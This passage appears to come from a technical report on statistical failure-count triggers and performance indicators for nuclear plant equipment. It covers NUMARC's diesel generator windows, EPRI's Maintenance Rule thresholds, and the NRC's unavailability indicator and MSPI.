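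The drawback of long windows is that they include old results. NUMARC concluded that fewer than 20 tests leave too much uncertainty for an owner to choose a course of action, while more than 100 could go back over four years and no longer represent the generator's present condition. Suppose p rises from 0.02 to 0.10. The expected number of failures in the last 100 tests reaches the trigger of eight only after 75 tests at the new level, which take about three years with two generators. The 20-test window contains only new results after ten months, but it then has only a 32% chance of containing at least three failures. Equipment tested only a few times between refuelings would take many years to fill even a 20-test window, so it needs another method.

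Using several windows also helps show whether a problem is new or old. The 1988 NRC contractors' report *A Reliability Program for Emergency Diesel Generators at Nuclear Power Plants*, by Lofgren, DeMoss and colleagues, proposed triggers of two failures in 20 tests, five in 50 and ten in 100 for the 0.95 target. If a generator reaches only the 100-test trigger, it probably had a problem that the owner has since corrected. If it reaches the 20-test and 50-test triggers but not the third, it is probably getting worse. If it reaches all three, the owner should declare it inoperable and improve the reliability program before relying on it again.

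Lofgren and colleagues treated two failures in 20 tests, on their own, as only a mild alert, because a generator exactly on target has two or more failures 26% of the time. NUMARC's trigger of three failures lowers the false-alarm probability to 7.5%, but it also lowers the probability of detecting a generator with a 10% chance of failing each test from 61% to 32%.

### Starting failures and running failures

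NUMARC's count is more complicated than the table shows, because it treats starting and running as separate tests. A generator may start and then fail to take the load, and some tests stop after the start. The owner therefore adds the failures in the last 20 starts to the failures in the last 20 attempts to run under load, and does the same for 50 and 100. In one of NUMARC's examples, a reactor's two generators have two failures in their last 50 starts and two in their last 50 load runs, which counts as four out of 50. Load runs are less frequent than starts, so NUMARC limits the load-run data to four years.

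If a combined failure probability of 5% is split evenly between starting and running, each has p = 0.025, and the chance of three or more failures in the 40 trials is 7.8%, close to the simple answer. If starting and running each fail 5% of the time, the chance is 32%, but the generator then completes only about 90% of its tests and misses its target.

### Overlapping windows and false alarms

The percentages in the table apply to a single window, but each new test creates another window by replacing the oldest result. NUMARC points out that a given number of failures is much more likely to occur in at least one of 50 overlapping windows of 50 tests than in one independent set of 50.

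The 20-test trigger raises an alarm when the first and third of three successive failures are at most 19 tests apart. At p = 0.05, an exact calculation shows that this takes 140 tests on average, compared with 265 if the owner checked separate blocks of 20 tests. With two generators tested monthly, a false alarm therefore comes after about six years on average instead of eleven. Overlapping windows also detect real problems sooner. At p = 0.10, the average wait is 40 tests instead of 62.

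The full rule has three windows, two kinds of test and several possible levels of reliability. NUMARC judged that direct analytical methods could not handle this combination, so it used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many random test histories for a generator of known reliability. The simulation gives the probabilities of false and correct alarms for each set of triggers, and NUMARC chose the triggers by balancing the two.

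### Which tests count

The count includes real emergencies and accidental starts as well as scheduled tests. A load run counts if it follows a successful start and meets one of three conditions: it responds to a real signal, it is the plant's regular load test, or it is planned to last at least an hour at half the design load or more. If maintenance staff find a fault that would have stopped the generator from starting, the fault counts as both a test and a failure, even though nobody tried to start the generator.

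NUMARC excludes some unsuccessful attempts because they say little about an emergency:

- a protective device stops the engine, but would be bypassed in an emergency;
- the fault lies in equipment that an emergency start does not need;
- staff stop the test because of a minor problem, such as a small leak, that would not have led to serious damage or failure;
- a component malfunction or operating error delays the generator, but staff can restart it and bring it to load within a few minutes.

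The last exclusion is the most debatable, because an emergency may not allow even a few minutes and the operators will be busy. It also gives the owner a reason to classify a doubtful case as recoverable.

Tests during a repair do not count, and neither does the successful test that confirms the repair. Mechanics have just worked on the generator when these tests are run, whereas in an emergency it has to start after weeks of standing idle. Including them would also lower the recorded failure rate. Suppose a generator fails one monthly test in ten, and each repair involves three successful starts. The record would then show one failure in 13 tests, or 7.7% instead of 10%. The extra successes would also push old failures out of the window sooner. The NRC's earlier *Periodic Testing of Diesel Generator Units Used as Onsite Electric Power Systems* (1977) also excluded tests made while looking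 for a fault, but it counted the test that confirmed the repair.

Preparing a generator for its test can bias the result in the same way. Most of these engines start on compressed air, and moisture that collects in the air tanks can prevent a start. Lofgren and colleagues warn that if staff drain the tanks just before every test, the generator will pass even when it would have failed in an emergency. They accept draining on a regular schedule unrelated to the tests, because the generator is then equally protected at all times.

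### A graded response

What the owner has to do depends on which triggers the failures have reached.

Even when a failure does not reach a trigger, the owner must find the cause, correct it and verify that the correction works. The owner also checks recent failures for a cause that could disable several generators at once or has recurred within a short time, and for severe consequences such as major damage.

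At one trigger, the investigation expands to all the failures in the count. The owner compares them with six parts of the reliability program, including testing, maintenance and root-cause analysis, and looks more closely at any part that contributed to two or more failures. The owner then estimates how much the planned changes would have helped. NUMARC gives each past failure a credit, Rᵢ, of 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.90, according to how confident staff are that the change would prevent it. With D tests in the record, the estimated reliability after the changes is

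R = 1 − (1/D) · Σ(1 − Rᵢ)

where the sum runs over the observed failures. In NUMARC's example, there are five failures in 100 tests, with credits of 0, 0.50, 0.25, 0.90 and 0. These leave 3.35 expected failures and a reliability of 0.9665, which is enough for the 0.95 target but not for 0.975. The method is open to optimism, because the people who choose the credits also designed the improvements. NUMARC itself says that owners must not use the estimate to predict reliability.

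If the failures reach both the 50-test and the 100-test trigger, the owner must also consider faults that have not yet occurred but are likely or would have serious consequences. If any generator has also failed three or more of its last 20 tests, staff watch its next five tests closely. If it fails again, it must pass seven consecutive tests, spaced one to seven days apart.

Seven tests without a failure are weak evidence that a repair worked. A generator that still fails one test in ten has a 48% chance of passing all seven, and the exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is 35%. The tests can expose a repair that has failed badly but are too few to show that the generator meets its target.

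NUMARC ends an alarm once the owner has completed the planned improvements and either the count has fallen below the trigger or two years have passed since the last failure. This prevents the long windows from keeping an alarm on for years after a successful repair.

### One bad generator among several

NUMARC pools the generators that serve a reactor to fill the windows faster, although owners may count different designs separately. As with the fleet of valves, pooling can hide one bad generator. Suppose a reactor has four generators, one of which fails 20% of its tests while the others fail 2%. The expected totals are 3.25 failures in 50 tests and 6.5 in 100, both below the triggers for the 0.95 target, so on average the rule would not require a check on the bad generator.

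NRC staff wanted a separate alert for each generator, and the internal memo *CRGR Review of Proposed Resolution of Generic Safety Issue B-56* (Beckjord, 1989) describes their disagreement with NUMARC. The staff's draft treated three failures in one generator's last 20 starts as a strong alert and required seven tests without a failure if the total rose to four in 25. NUMARC wanted such tests only if the combined record of the reactor's generators had already produced a strong alert. If the 20% failure probability in the example applies to starting alone, the bad generator has a 79% chance of three or more failures in 20 starts, so the staff's rule would probably catch it, but 20 starts take 20 months with monthly tests.

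### Testing more often after failures

The NRC's 1977 guide required a plant to show, before entering service, that its generators could pass 69 consecutive tests. The number comes from the reliability goal of 0.99 at 50% confidence. A generator that fails one test in 100 on average has a 50% chance (0.99⁶⁹) of passing all 69. Afterwards, the interval between tests depended on the number of failures in the reactor's last 100 valid tests. The last three columns of the table give the binomial probability that a record of 100 tests leads to each interval.

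| Failures in 100 tests | Longest test interval | p = 0.01 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31 days | 74% | 40% | 2% |
| 2 | 14 days | 18% | 27% | 4% |
| 3 | 7 days | 6% | 18% | 9% |
| 4 or more | 3 days | 2% | 14% | 86% |

At a failure probability of 0.06, the average that had prompted concern, most plants would have had to test every three days. Even a plant at the goal had a 26% chance of having to test more often than monthly. A plant at the industry-wide reliability for 1989, which Beckjord gives as 98%, had a 60% chance.

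The schedule produced data faster, so the owner could tell much sooner whether a decline was real or a repair had worked. With two generators, 100 tests take more than four years if each is tested monthly, but only five months if each is tested every three days.

However, frequent starts put more strain on the engine. Lofgren and colleagues distinguish between failures caused by starting and running the engine and failures that develop while it is idle, and recommend a test interval that balances the two. Suppose a generator tested monthly fails 4% of its tests, half from idle faults and half from the strain of starting. Testing every three days cuts the first kind to about 0.2% of tests but leaves the second at 2%. With ten times as many tests, the generator fails 2.7 times a year instead of 0.5. If each repair takes 72 hours, which was the usual limit for a generator out of service, repairs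 take up 2.2% of the year instead of 0.4%. Meanwhile, the average chance of a hidden idle fault falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the additional repair time outweighs the benefit of earlier detection. Any lasting wear from the extra starts would make the generator even less available.

This calculation shows how accelerated testing could do harm, but the actual wear is hard to measure. The generators tested most often were those that had already failed most often, so a higher failure rate among them would not prove that the tests caused it. The NRC's *Emergency Diesel Generator Executive Summary*, which covers 1987 to 1993, estimates reliability, leaving out maintenance outages, at 0.985 to 0.987 for plants that reported under the 1977 guide and 0.984 for other plants. This rough comparison gives no sign of widespread damage, but the second estimate rests on limited data from unplanned starts alone,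 and the comparison does not separate generators by how often their owners tested them.

The NRC moved away from accelerated testing in stages. In 1982, its staff proposed a milder version, which called for more frequent tests once an individual generator had failed 2 of 20 tests. Lofgren and colleagues recommended reviewing the reliability program instead of adding tests. NUMARC let owners start and load the engine gradually in monthly tests to reduce stress and wear. According to Beckjord's memo, the draft of the new guide reduced accelerated testing and eliminated cold fast starts, in which an engine goes quickly to full speed without warming up. The NRC issued the new guide in July 1993 and withdrew the 1977 guide the following month.

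### Current guidance and reliability

The NRC's 2021 guide has no failure-count triggers of its own. For diesel generators, it endorses a testing standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with some additions, and refers to separate maintenance guidance, under which owners set performance criteria for their equipment. For new types of emergency power source, other than diesels and combustion turbines, it specifies 95% reliability with 95% confidence. Demonstrating this takes the 59 failure-free tests calculated earlier, or more if some fail.

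Counting failed tests misses the time a generator is out for maintenance, because staff don't run a scheduled test on a generator they have taken apart. From 1987 to 1993, generators at plants reporting under the 1977 guide had an average reliability of 0.987 where the target was 0.95, and 0.985 where it was 0.975, excluding maintenance outages. Including those outages lowered the averages to 0.956 and 0.954, so the second group missed its target. The station blackout rule had assumed that a generator would be out for maintenance 0.7% of the time, but the NRC estimated 3%.

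Short tests can also miss faults. The NRC found that many leaks and loose parts appeared only after a generator had run for more than an hour, so the endurance run every 18 months is more likely to find them than the monthly test.

*Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) analyzed failures at American plants from 1998 to 2022. Over the last ten years of that period, the main emergency generators became less likely to fail when starting or taking on load, and they spent less time out of service. But the generators that supply the high-pressure core spray, an emergency cooling system at some reactors, became more likely to fail to start. Ma analyzed the two groups separately; a combined figure could have hidden this increase.

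## Nuclear pumps and valves tested a few times per fuel cycle

Many pumps and valves in a nuclear plant each produce eight or fewer test results in two years, because staff test them once a quarter or only when the reactor shuts down to refuel. A diesel generator in the same plant, tested monthly, produces 24. Operators of American plants must still judge, over roughly the same period, whether maintenance is keeping each pump and valve reliable.

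The NRC issued the Maintenance Rule, a federal regulation (10 CFR 50.65), in 1991, and it took effect in July 1996. Under the rule, a plant's owner sets limits for its equipment, often a maximum number of failures per operating cycle. Equipment within its limits stays under ordinary preventive maintenance. If an item exceeds a limit, the owner must consider moving it to the (a)(1) list, named after a paragraph of the rule. Items on that list get improvement goals and closer monitoring. Many owners count only failures that better maintenance would have prevented.

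### The dispute of 1996

The first inspections found that many limits had no clear basis. *Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned* (Callan, 1997) summarized 18 of these inspections for the NRC's commissioners. Many owners had allowed every item the same number of failures per cycle, regardless of how often it had to operate. Some of these limits implied much lower reliability than the plant's own risk model, which estimates the chance of an accident from equipment failure probabilities. For example, two failures in eight tests is a failure rate of 25%, while the risk model may assume 1%.

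The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected that the NRC was enforcing a new position and should first issue more guidance. The NRC rejected this objection in a letter of 22 October 1996. Owners also feared they would have to record every test and every real use of each item to estimate its failure probability.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, addressed this second concern in its white paper 96-11-01 of November 1996, which EPRI (2002) reprinted with a March 1997 sequel. According to the first paper, the NRC had asked in its letter for a clear link to the risk model but not for a highly sophisticated analysis. EPRI argued that owners could provide this link without recording every test, and that even complete test records would not let them measure reliability.

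### What one failure in ten tests can prove

EPRI estimated that an item tested quarterly would rarely have more than 20 demands per fuel cycle, even counting real uses and extra tests, and that some equipment would have four or fewer.

If an item fails one of ten tests, the best estimate of its failure probability p is 0.1, but EPRI's 80% bounds are 0.01 and 0.34. At p = 0.01, an item still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten tests, and at p = 0.34 it has about a 10% chance of failing no more than once. The same record is consistent with an item as reliable as assumed in the risk model and with one that fails a third of its tests. With two failures in ten tests, the bounds are still far apart, at 0.055 and 0.45.

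Equipment that runs continuously poses the same problem. The 1997 paper calculates that a year of running without a failure shows, at 80% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 1.6 per year. Risk models typically assume rates between 0.01 and 0.5 per year.

EPRI acknowledged that an owner could get a better estimate by combining data from several cycles or similar items. But it argued that the rule requires owners to monitor individual items over single cycles, and that a long record gives only average performance.

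### Taking the failure probability from the risk model

EPRI therefore reversed the calculation. The owner takes the failure probability p from the risk model and works out how many failures would be surprising if that value were correct. With p = 0.01 and 20 tests, the chance of no failures is 81.8%, of one 16.5%, and of two 1.6%. One failure could easily be bad luck, but two would be rare, so the owner allows one failure per cycle and sets the failure threshold at two.

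The 1997 paper extends the method to failures that arrive over time, using the Poisson formula. It suggests a false-alarm probability of 5% to 10% per item per cycle and advises owners not to accept more than 10%. The limit then depends on the expected number of failures in the cycle:

| Expected failures | Failures allowed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5% |
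| 0.5 | 1 | 9.0% |
| 1.3 | 3 | 4.3% |

One of EPRI's examples is a standby motor that is tested every six months and has a failure rate of 0.08 per year. Over a two-year cycle, the expected number of failures is 0.16. The chance of one failure is about 13% and the chance of two is about 1%, so EPRI again allows one failure.

The two papers disagree about very reliable equipment. The first recommends a threshold of two failures even when the probability of failure per test is as low as 0.001. At that probability, an item tested ten times per cycle has an expected 0.01 failures per cycle, and by the second paper's reasoning even one failure would be an exceedance.

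Pumps that alternate between running and standby can fail in either state. An owner could set a limit for each kind of failure and add the two, but EPRI notes that adding the expected numbers of failures first, then setting one limit from the total, is usually stricter. If the owner expects 0.1 failures of each kind, separate limits would allow one of each, or two in total, whereas a limit based on the combined 0.2 would allow only one. With a combined limit, an excess of one kind can go unnoticed. EPRI accepted this because it considered both kinds to be results of the same gradual deterioration.

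### Degraded equipment that stays within the limit

EPRI chose the limits to control false alarms and did not calculate their power. The table gives the binomial probability that an item fails at least twice in one cycle. The first column of probabilities is for an item as reliable as the risk model assumes, and the other columns are for degraded items.

| Tests per cycle | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.20 |
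|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06% | 1.4% | 5% | 18% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 6% | 19% | 50% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 26% | 61% | 93% |

With quarterly tests, an item that has become ten times as likely to fail stays within the limit in about four cycles out of five. If the owner counts failures over a rolling 24 months, the alarm comes after 29 tests on average, or about seven years. If the item has become five times as likely to fail, the alarm comes after 22 years on average.

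EPRI claimed that a threshold of two remains appropriate for anything from zero to more than 20 tests, so a rough estimate of the number of tests is enough. This is reasonable for false alarms, which stay below 2% throughout that range. But power at p = 0.10 rises from 5% with four tests to 61% with 20, and an item tested once per cycle can never reach the threshold. The 1997 paper notes that a threshold of two assumes at least two tests or real uses, and suggests that the second could come just after the cycle ends.

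Starting a new count each cycle also discards evidence. Suppose a valve fails one of its eight tests in every cycle. It never exceeds the limit, but after five cycles it has failed five tests out of 40. If its failure probability were 0.01, the chance of five or more failures would be about one in 20,000.

### False alarms across 300 items

A false-alarm probability that is small for one item can still produce many false alarms across a plant. If an owner monitors 300 items, each with p = 0.01 and 20 tests per cycle, about five will exceed the limit by chance. At the 10% false-alarm probability that the 1997 paper allows, 30 would. EPRI warned that owners generally cannot tell which exceedances are due to chance, so sound equipment is likely to be put on the (a)(1) list, which adds to costs and confuses efforts to improve maintenance.

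This weakens the first paper's claim that two failures on one item are very unlikely to be random. The claim is true of an item chosen in advance, but an owner who looks through 300 records should expect to find a few items that failed twice by chance. Raising the threshold to three failures would cut expected false alarms from five to 0.3 per cycle, but would also roughly halve the power at p = 0.10, as the same change did for diesel generators.

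With quarterly tests, missed faults are a bigger problem than false alarms. Suppose 290 of the 300 items have p = 0.01 and the other ten have p = 0.10. On average, 0.8 healthy items and 1.9 degraded ones exceed the limit each cycle. Most alarms are then genuine, but about eight of the ten degraded items remain undetected.

### Reviewing the cause of every failure

The main reply to these objections is that owners act after the first failure. Under the later guideline in EPRI's collection, written by a group of plant owners, any functional failure calls for a documented decision on whether to set goals, even if the item is within its limit. Staff determine whether maintenance contributed to the failure, whether the repair will prevent a recurrence, and whether other failures had the same cause.

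If a failure that maintenance should have prevented happens again, the guideline requires the owner to put the item on the (a)(1) list, however many failures it has had in total. The second failure counts as a repeat only if it comes after the correction for the first. The NRC's *Maintenance Rule Frequently Asked Questions* (2000) describes a repeat as the same failure with the same cause.

Reviewing every failure is a threshold of one with a mild consequence, and it catches more degraded items than the limit does. With eight tests, an item at p = 0.10 has a 57% chance of at least one failure in a cycle, compared with 19% for two or more. In the example of 300 items, about four of the ten degraded ones fail exactly once in a cycle, as do about 22 healthy ones. The failure count cannot distinguish these two groups, but examining the failed parts may. If a bearing seized because nobody had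 greased it, the owner has found a maintenance problem after a single failure.

The review depends on staff being willing to record failures and look for their causes. Callan found that some owners seemed reluctant to classify failures as preventable by maintenance, although such a failure is not in itself a violation. Their reluctance had led to violations for inadequate monitoring. Even a thorough review cannot help when a degraded item passes all its tests, as about four of the ten would in an average cycle.

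The guideline also says that a completed repair is not enough reason to keep an item off the (a)(1) list unless there is high confidence that the repair will work. Owners who change a limit after an item has exceeded it should, according to the guideline, document their reasons well so that the change does not look like a way to avoid the list.

### Longer windows and condition monitoring

The NRC finished its first round of inspections in July 1998. *Lessons Learned From Maintenance Rule Baseline Inspections* (Wong, Talbot et al., 1999) reviewed 68 inspections at operating plants and concluded that owners had generally implemented the rule. In the early inspections, however, some owners could not adequately justify limits that departed from their risk models. The NRC accepted EPRI's method at inspections if owners used it appropriately, but never officially endorsed EPRI's papers on it.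 NRC staff thought that with enough tests, owners should be able to set limits that reveal when results contradict the risk model.

For rarely tested equipment, the 1997 paper suggested counting failures over three or four years to avoid a limit of zero. In December 1999, a questioner asked the NRC about this approach. Eight tests in 24 months had led to a limit of zero, but 12 tests in 36 months might justify allowing one failure or two. The NRC allowed longer periods but warned that they could mask performance problems.

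The binomial formula supports this warning. At p = 0.10, an item has a 57% chance of exceeding a limit of zero failures in 24 months. Over 36 months, the chance falls to 34% with one failure allowed and 11% with two. The longer window increases power only if the limit stays the same. If the owner allows one failure in both cases, extending the window from 24 to 48 months raises the chance of an alarm from 19% to 49%, while the false-alarm probability at p = 0.01 rises only from 0.3% to 1.1%.

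The NRC generally expected owners to look for repeat failures over the previous two operating cycles or three years, whichever was shorter. For equipment tested very rarely, it told them to base the period on the test interval instead. One of its examples is the leak test that plants performed every ten years on the whole containment, the sealed building around the reactor.

The draft revision of the NRC's main guide to the rule, *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), keeps the 1996 position. Owners who rely on their risk models must show that the number of failures they allow is consistent with those models. For standby equipment, this requires at least a reasonable estimate of the number of tests and real uses. If the allowed number is too small to reveal a trend, the owner should monitor the condition of the equipment or some other measure of performance.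 The final version, which the NRC (2018) issued that September, endorses an updated industry guideline.

Condition monitoring gets more information from each test by recording a measurement as well as a pass or failure. In 1998, the NRC approved this approach for the valves that seal pipes leading out of the containment. The regulatory limit on their leakage was 60% of the maximum allowed for the containment, and the owner proposed to act at 45%. If three successive tests gave 25%, 35% and 45%, the valves would have passed every time, but the owner would know they were getting worse. Measurements can show this kind of decline in seals that wear gradually, but not in a relay that works perfectly until it breaks, so the relay's owner still has to rely on counting failures and finding their causes.

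## The nuclear unavailability indicator: an alarm set off by one failure

Under the Maintenance Rule, a rarely tested pump can deteriorate for years without reaching its limit of two failures. Another NRC programme, the Reactor Oversight Process, had the opposite problem. It measured how long systems were unavailable instead of counting failures, and one failure of a rarely tested system could move a reactor straight from the best of four performance bands to the worst.

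The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes four color bands. A green indicator brings only routine inspection, and a white one may bring additional inspection. Yellow requires specific action by the NRC, and red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

### Adding up unavailable hours

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001) gives the rules for calculating the unavailability indicator. The indicator covers four safety systems at each reactor: the emergency generators, high-pressure injection of cooling water, and two systems that remove heat from the reactor. Most systems have two or more *trains*, which are redundant sets of equipment.

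For each train, the owner added up three kinds of hours:

- planned hours, when staff took the train out of service for maintenance or testing;
- unplanned hours, from the discovery of a fault until the train was back in service;
- fault exposure hours, when the train was broken and nobody knew.

The owner divided the total for the last 12 quarters by the number of hours the plant needed the train in that period, then averaged the results over the system's trains. For a train the plant always needs, 12 quarters are 26,280 hours.

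Often nobody could tell when a fault had begun, so the owner assumed it had lasted for half the time since the last successful test. This is the same T/2 estimate used for shutdown valves.

### How the charge grows with the test interval

Suppose a train fails a test that staff run every 18 months. The owner counts the train as unavailable but undetected for half that interval, which is nine months, or 6,570 hours. That is 25% of the 36-month window for this train, and 12.5% when averaged with a second train that has had no outages. If staff had tested monthly, the owner would have counted about 15 days, or 0.7% when averaged across the two trains.

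In general, one failure adds T/(2WN) to the indicator, where W is the window and N the number of trains. The guideline gives these thresholds for pressurized water reactors, the most common type in the United States:

| System | White above | Yellow above | Red above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency generators (up to two) | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| High-pressure injection | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Auxiliary feedwater | 2% | 6% | 12% |
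| Residual heat removal | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |

A charge of 12.5% exceeds every red threshold in the table. For a high-pressure injection system with two trains and no other outages, the test interval alone decides which color a single failure produces:

| Test interval | Hidden hours charged | Share of the train's window | Average over two trains | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 365 | 1.4% | 0.7% | Green |
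| 3 months | 1,095 | 4.2% | 2.1% | White |
| 12 months | 4,380 | 17% | 8.3% | Yellow |
| 18 months | 6,570 | 25% | 12.5% | Red |

Counting T/2 of downtime for each failure is right on average, but the result for one plant varies widely. If a train fails at 0.000001 per hour, the rate assumed earlier for a shutdown valve, and is tested every 18 months, its true average unavailability from hidden faults is 0.66%. Over a three-year window, about 97% of such trains record no failure and get a figure of zero, while nearly 3% record one and get 25%. Hardly any get a figure near 0.66%. A healthy two-train system has a 5% chance of a failure in the window, so about one such system in 20 would be red at any time.

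The red thresholds were meant for much worse equipment. According to the NRC, they mark the unavailability at which core damage frequency rose by one in 10,000 per year in the risk models. That calculation treats unavailability as the equipment's long-run average, and one failure is not enough to establish that average.

### Resetting the hours

The first repair let owners remove the hidden hours after a time. The NRC's *Resetting Fault Exposure Hours for Safety System Unavailability Performance Indicators* (2001) lists the four conditions then in force:

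- four quarters had passed since the discovery of the fault;
- the fault accounted for at least 336 hidden hours, and the indicator had left the green band;
- the owner had taken corrective action to prevent a recurrence;
- the NRC had completed its additional inspection and closed any open items.

The minimum of 336 hours is two weeks, which is the unavailability counted for a failure found by a test done every 28 days. Most failures found by monthly or rarer tests therefore qualified for a reset if the indicator had left green. A reset shortened a false alarm from as much as three years to about one but did not prevent it, and the plant still went through the extra inspection.

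Resets also made it harder for the public to see how a plant had performed in the past, which the NRC had not intended. An owner reset the hours by changing the figure for the quarter in which they had occurred, and the NRC's website then recalculated every quarter since. In December 2001, the agency changed the procedure so that the calculation subtracted the hours only from the quarter in which the plant first met all four conditions, and the earlier results stayed on display. The NRC asked owners who had already reset their hours to re-enter them and repeat the reset under the new procedure.

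The Nuclear Energy Institute illustrates the new procedure with a train assigned 500 hidden hours in the first quarter of 2000. The train's unavailability rises from 1.7% to 3.5%, above the white threshold of 2.5%, and is still 3.2% at the end of the year. The reset lowers it to 1.3% in the first quarter of 2001, but the record still shows four quarters above the threshold. Without a reset, the 500 hours would have stayed in the window until the end of 2002.

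### Leaving out faults with an unknown start

The same guideline, which took effect in January 2002, made a larger change by removing the T/2 hours from the calculation when the owner cannot determine when a fault began. The owner instead reports those hours in a comment, and NRC inspectors assess how serious the failure was. Hidden hours still count if the fault's start is known, for example because lightning struck the equipment or an operator left a valve in the wrong position.

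This removed the false alarms but also most of the indicator's power. If a train fails its 18-month test and the repair takes 72 hours, the failure now adds 0.14% to the two-train average. Previously, the hidden time alone added 12.5%. Even if the train failed both tests in the window, the two repairs would add less than 0.3%, and the system could easily remain green.

The change also gave owners a reason not to find out when a fault began, since a known start time could add thousands of hours of unavailability. As a safeguard, the guideline calls for a documented analysis of when the failure occurred, which management must review. The NRC treated the exclusion as temporary, until it had an indicator that measured reliability directly.

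### Separating lost time from failed tests

That indicator was the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI), which the NRC and the industry adopted in April 2006. Mitigating systems prevent core damage after something else has gone wrong. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, a 2005 report on a trial at 20 reactors, explains the method and the reasons for it. Counting T/2 hours for a failure tended to overstate risk. The old thresholds were also largely the same at every plant, although a given system matters much more at some plants than at others. And a fault in shared equipment could be counted several times. In one Nuclear Energy Institute example, a three-hour outage of a cooling-water train adds three hours to each of four other systems.

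The index estimates how much a system's recent performance has changed the yearly frequency of core damage:

MSPI = Σ B · (U − U₀) + Σ B · (P − P₀)

The first sum covers the system's trains. U is the fraction of time a train was out of service over the last 12 quarters, and U₀ is its baseline. The second sum covers individual pumps, valves and generators, where P is the estimated failure probability and P₀ is the industry baseline. The weight B, the Birnbaum importance, comes from the plant's own risk model. It is how much the yearly frequency of core damage would rise if the item went from never failing to always failing.

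Hidden time no longer appears in either sum. NEI's *Methodologies for Computing the Unavailability Index, the Unreliability Index* (2005), a draft of the detailed rules, includes in U the hours lost to planned maintenance and testing and the hours needed to restore a train after a fault is discovered. P counts the failed test as one failure among all the tests in the window. The index turns white above one in a million per year, yellow above one in 100,000 and red above one in 10,000. It can be negative if the equipment has done better than its baseline.

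### Combining a few tests with industry experience

If owners calculated P by dividing failures by tests, rare testing would still cause false alarms. Two standby pumps tested quarterly produce 24 results in 12 quarters. One failure in those 24 tests would give P = 4.2%, or 22 times the industry average of 0.19%.

The index avoids this with *Bayesian updating*, which combines the new results with what was known beforehand. The formula is

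P = (a + failures)/(a + b + tests)

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the earlier knowledge, called the *prior*, as if it consisted of *a* failures and *b* successes. For these pumps, *a* = 0.497 and *b* = 261, and *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the industry average. After 24 tests without a failure, *P* is 0.17%. With one failure in the 24 tests, it is 1.497/285.5, or 0.52%.

The prior is deliberately weak, equivalent to only half a failure. With *a* close to 0.5, the first failure triples the estimate compared with a clean record, however many tests there were. Each quarter, the calculation starts again from the same prior and uses only the latest 12 quarters of data, so old successes do not accumulate as they do in the Norwegian method for valves.

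When there are very few tests, however, even this prior outweighs their results. The prior for a motor-operated valve is a = 0.499 and b = 712. Two such valves, each tested every 18 months, produce four results in the three-year window. If all four are failures, the formula still gives P = 4.499/716.5, or 0.6%.

### Limiting the effect of one failure

A small change in P can still produce an alarm if B is large. The NRC estimated that in 17 to 24% of the systems in the trial, one failure beyond the expected number could turn the index white. NEI pointed out in its draft that a system averaging three failures in three years will sometimes have four, and that such ordinary variation should not change the index's color.

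The solution was a cap. The most significant failure in the window can add no more than 0.5 in a million to the index, half the amount needed for white. Suppose a reactor has two diesel generators, each with B = 0.0002 per year, and staff start each one monthly, making 72 starts in 12 quarters. The industry baseline for failure to start is 0.5%, with a = 0.492 and b = 97.9. If nothing else has changed, the index is as follows, in millionths per year:

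| Failures in 72 starts | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

For these generators, the cap has the same effect as raising the failure threshold from one to two. According to the binomial formula, this lowers the false-alarm probability in one window from 30% to 5% if the generators are exactly at the baseline. It also lowers the power from 77% to 42% if they have become four times as likely to fail.

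The cap applies only at the boundary between green and white. The NRC does not apply it when the uncapped index would reach yellow, because it did not want to discount a failure of that importance. Oddly, this means that one failure that adds nine in a million to the index may leave a system green, while one that adds slightly more can turn it yellow. The trial found no single failure large enough to do this, but the NRC could not rule it out at other plants.

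### Limiting how many failures can be ignored

In other cases, B is so small that no possible test record could set off the alarm, just as none could under the 30-day rule with quarterly tests. Suppose two standby pumps tested quarterly each have B = 0.000002 per year. If each pump fails all 12 of its tests, P rises to 8.6% and the index to about 0.3 in a million, a third of the white threshold.

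The NRC therefore added a second limit, on the number of failures, regardless of their effect on risk. If one type of component in a system fails too often in three years, the system turns white whatever the index. The limit depends on how many failures the NRC would expect given the number of components and tests, and the agency set it high enough to make false alarms rare. NEI's draft justifies such a limit on the grounds that a plant that lets one system deteriorate badly, even an unimportant one, may be neglecting others.

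In about a third of the 100 systems in the trial, every type of component would have reached this limit before the index turned white. That share fell to 20% when NRC staff included failures with a shared cause, which the industry's original draft had left out. If one pump has become less reliable, the same problem may well affect the pumps beside it, so each failure should count for more. At one plant with a highly redundant system, this change reduced the number of failures needed to turn the index white from more than 30 to five or six.

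### What the trial found

Owners submitted data from September 2002 to February 2003, and the NRC checked them against its own records and risk models. The most important error was in the baselines. The industry's draft was presented as describing performance in 1995 to 1997, but its failure rates dated from the 1970s to the early 1990s and were generally two to four times too high. They predicted 177 failures at the 20 reactors in the three years before the trial, but only 72 had occurred, so a system could become much worse than the industry average and still look good. The NRC replaced them with rates from 1999 to 2001, which predicted 84 failures.

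The NRC's research staff, who made these checks, also found counting mistakes. One plant appeared to have entered the same failure in every quarter for three years, so it was counted 12 times. Others had added up the tests of several components and entered the total for each one, which made the failure probability look too low.

Once the index was large enough to matter, results from the plants' risk models and the NRC's models generally agreed within a factor of three, but only after the NRC had resolved many differences between the two sets of models. The NRC then compared the index with the old indicator and with inspectors' findings for 77 failures, and concluded that the index was consistently the better measure. This is a judgment about overall agreement, because nobody knew the true condition of the equipment.

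### Would a better prior make the limits unnecessary?

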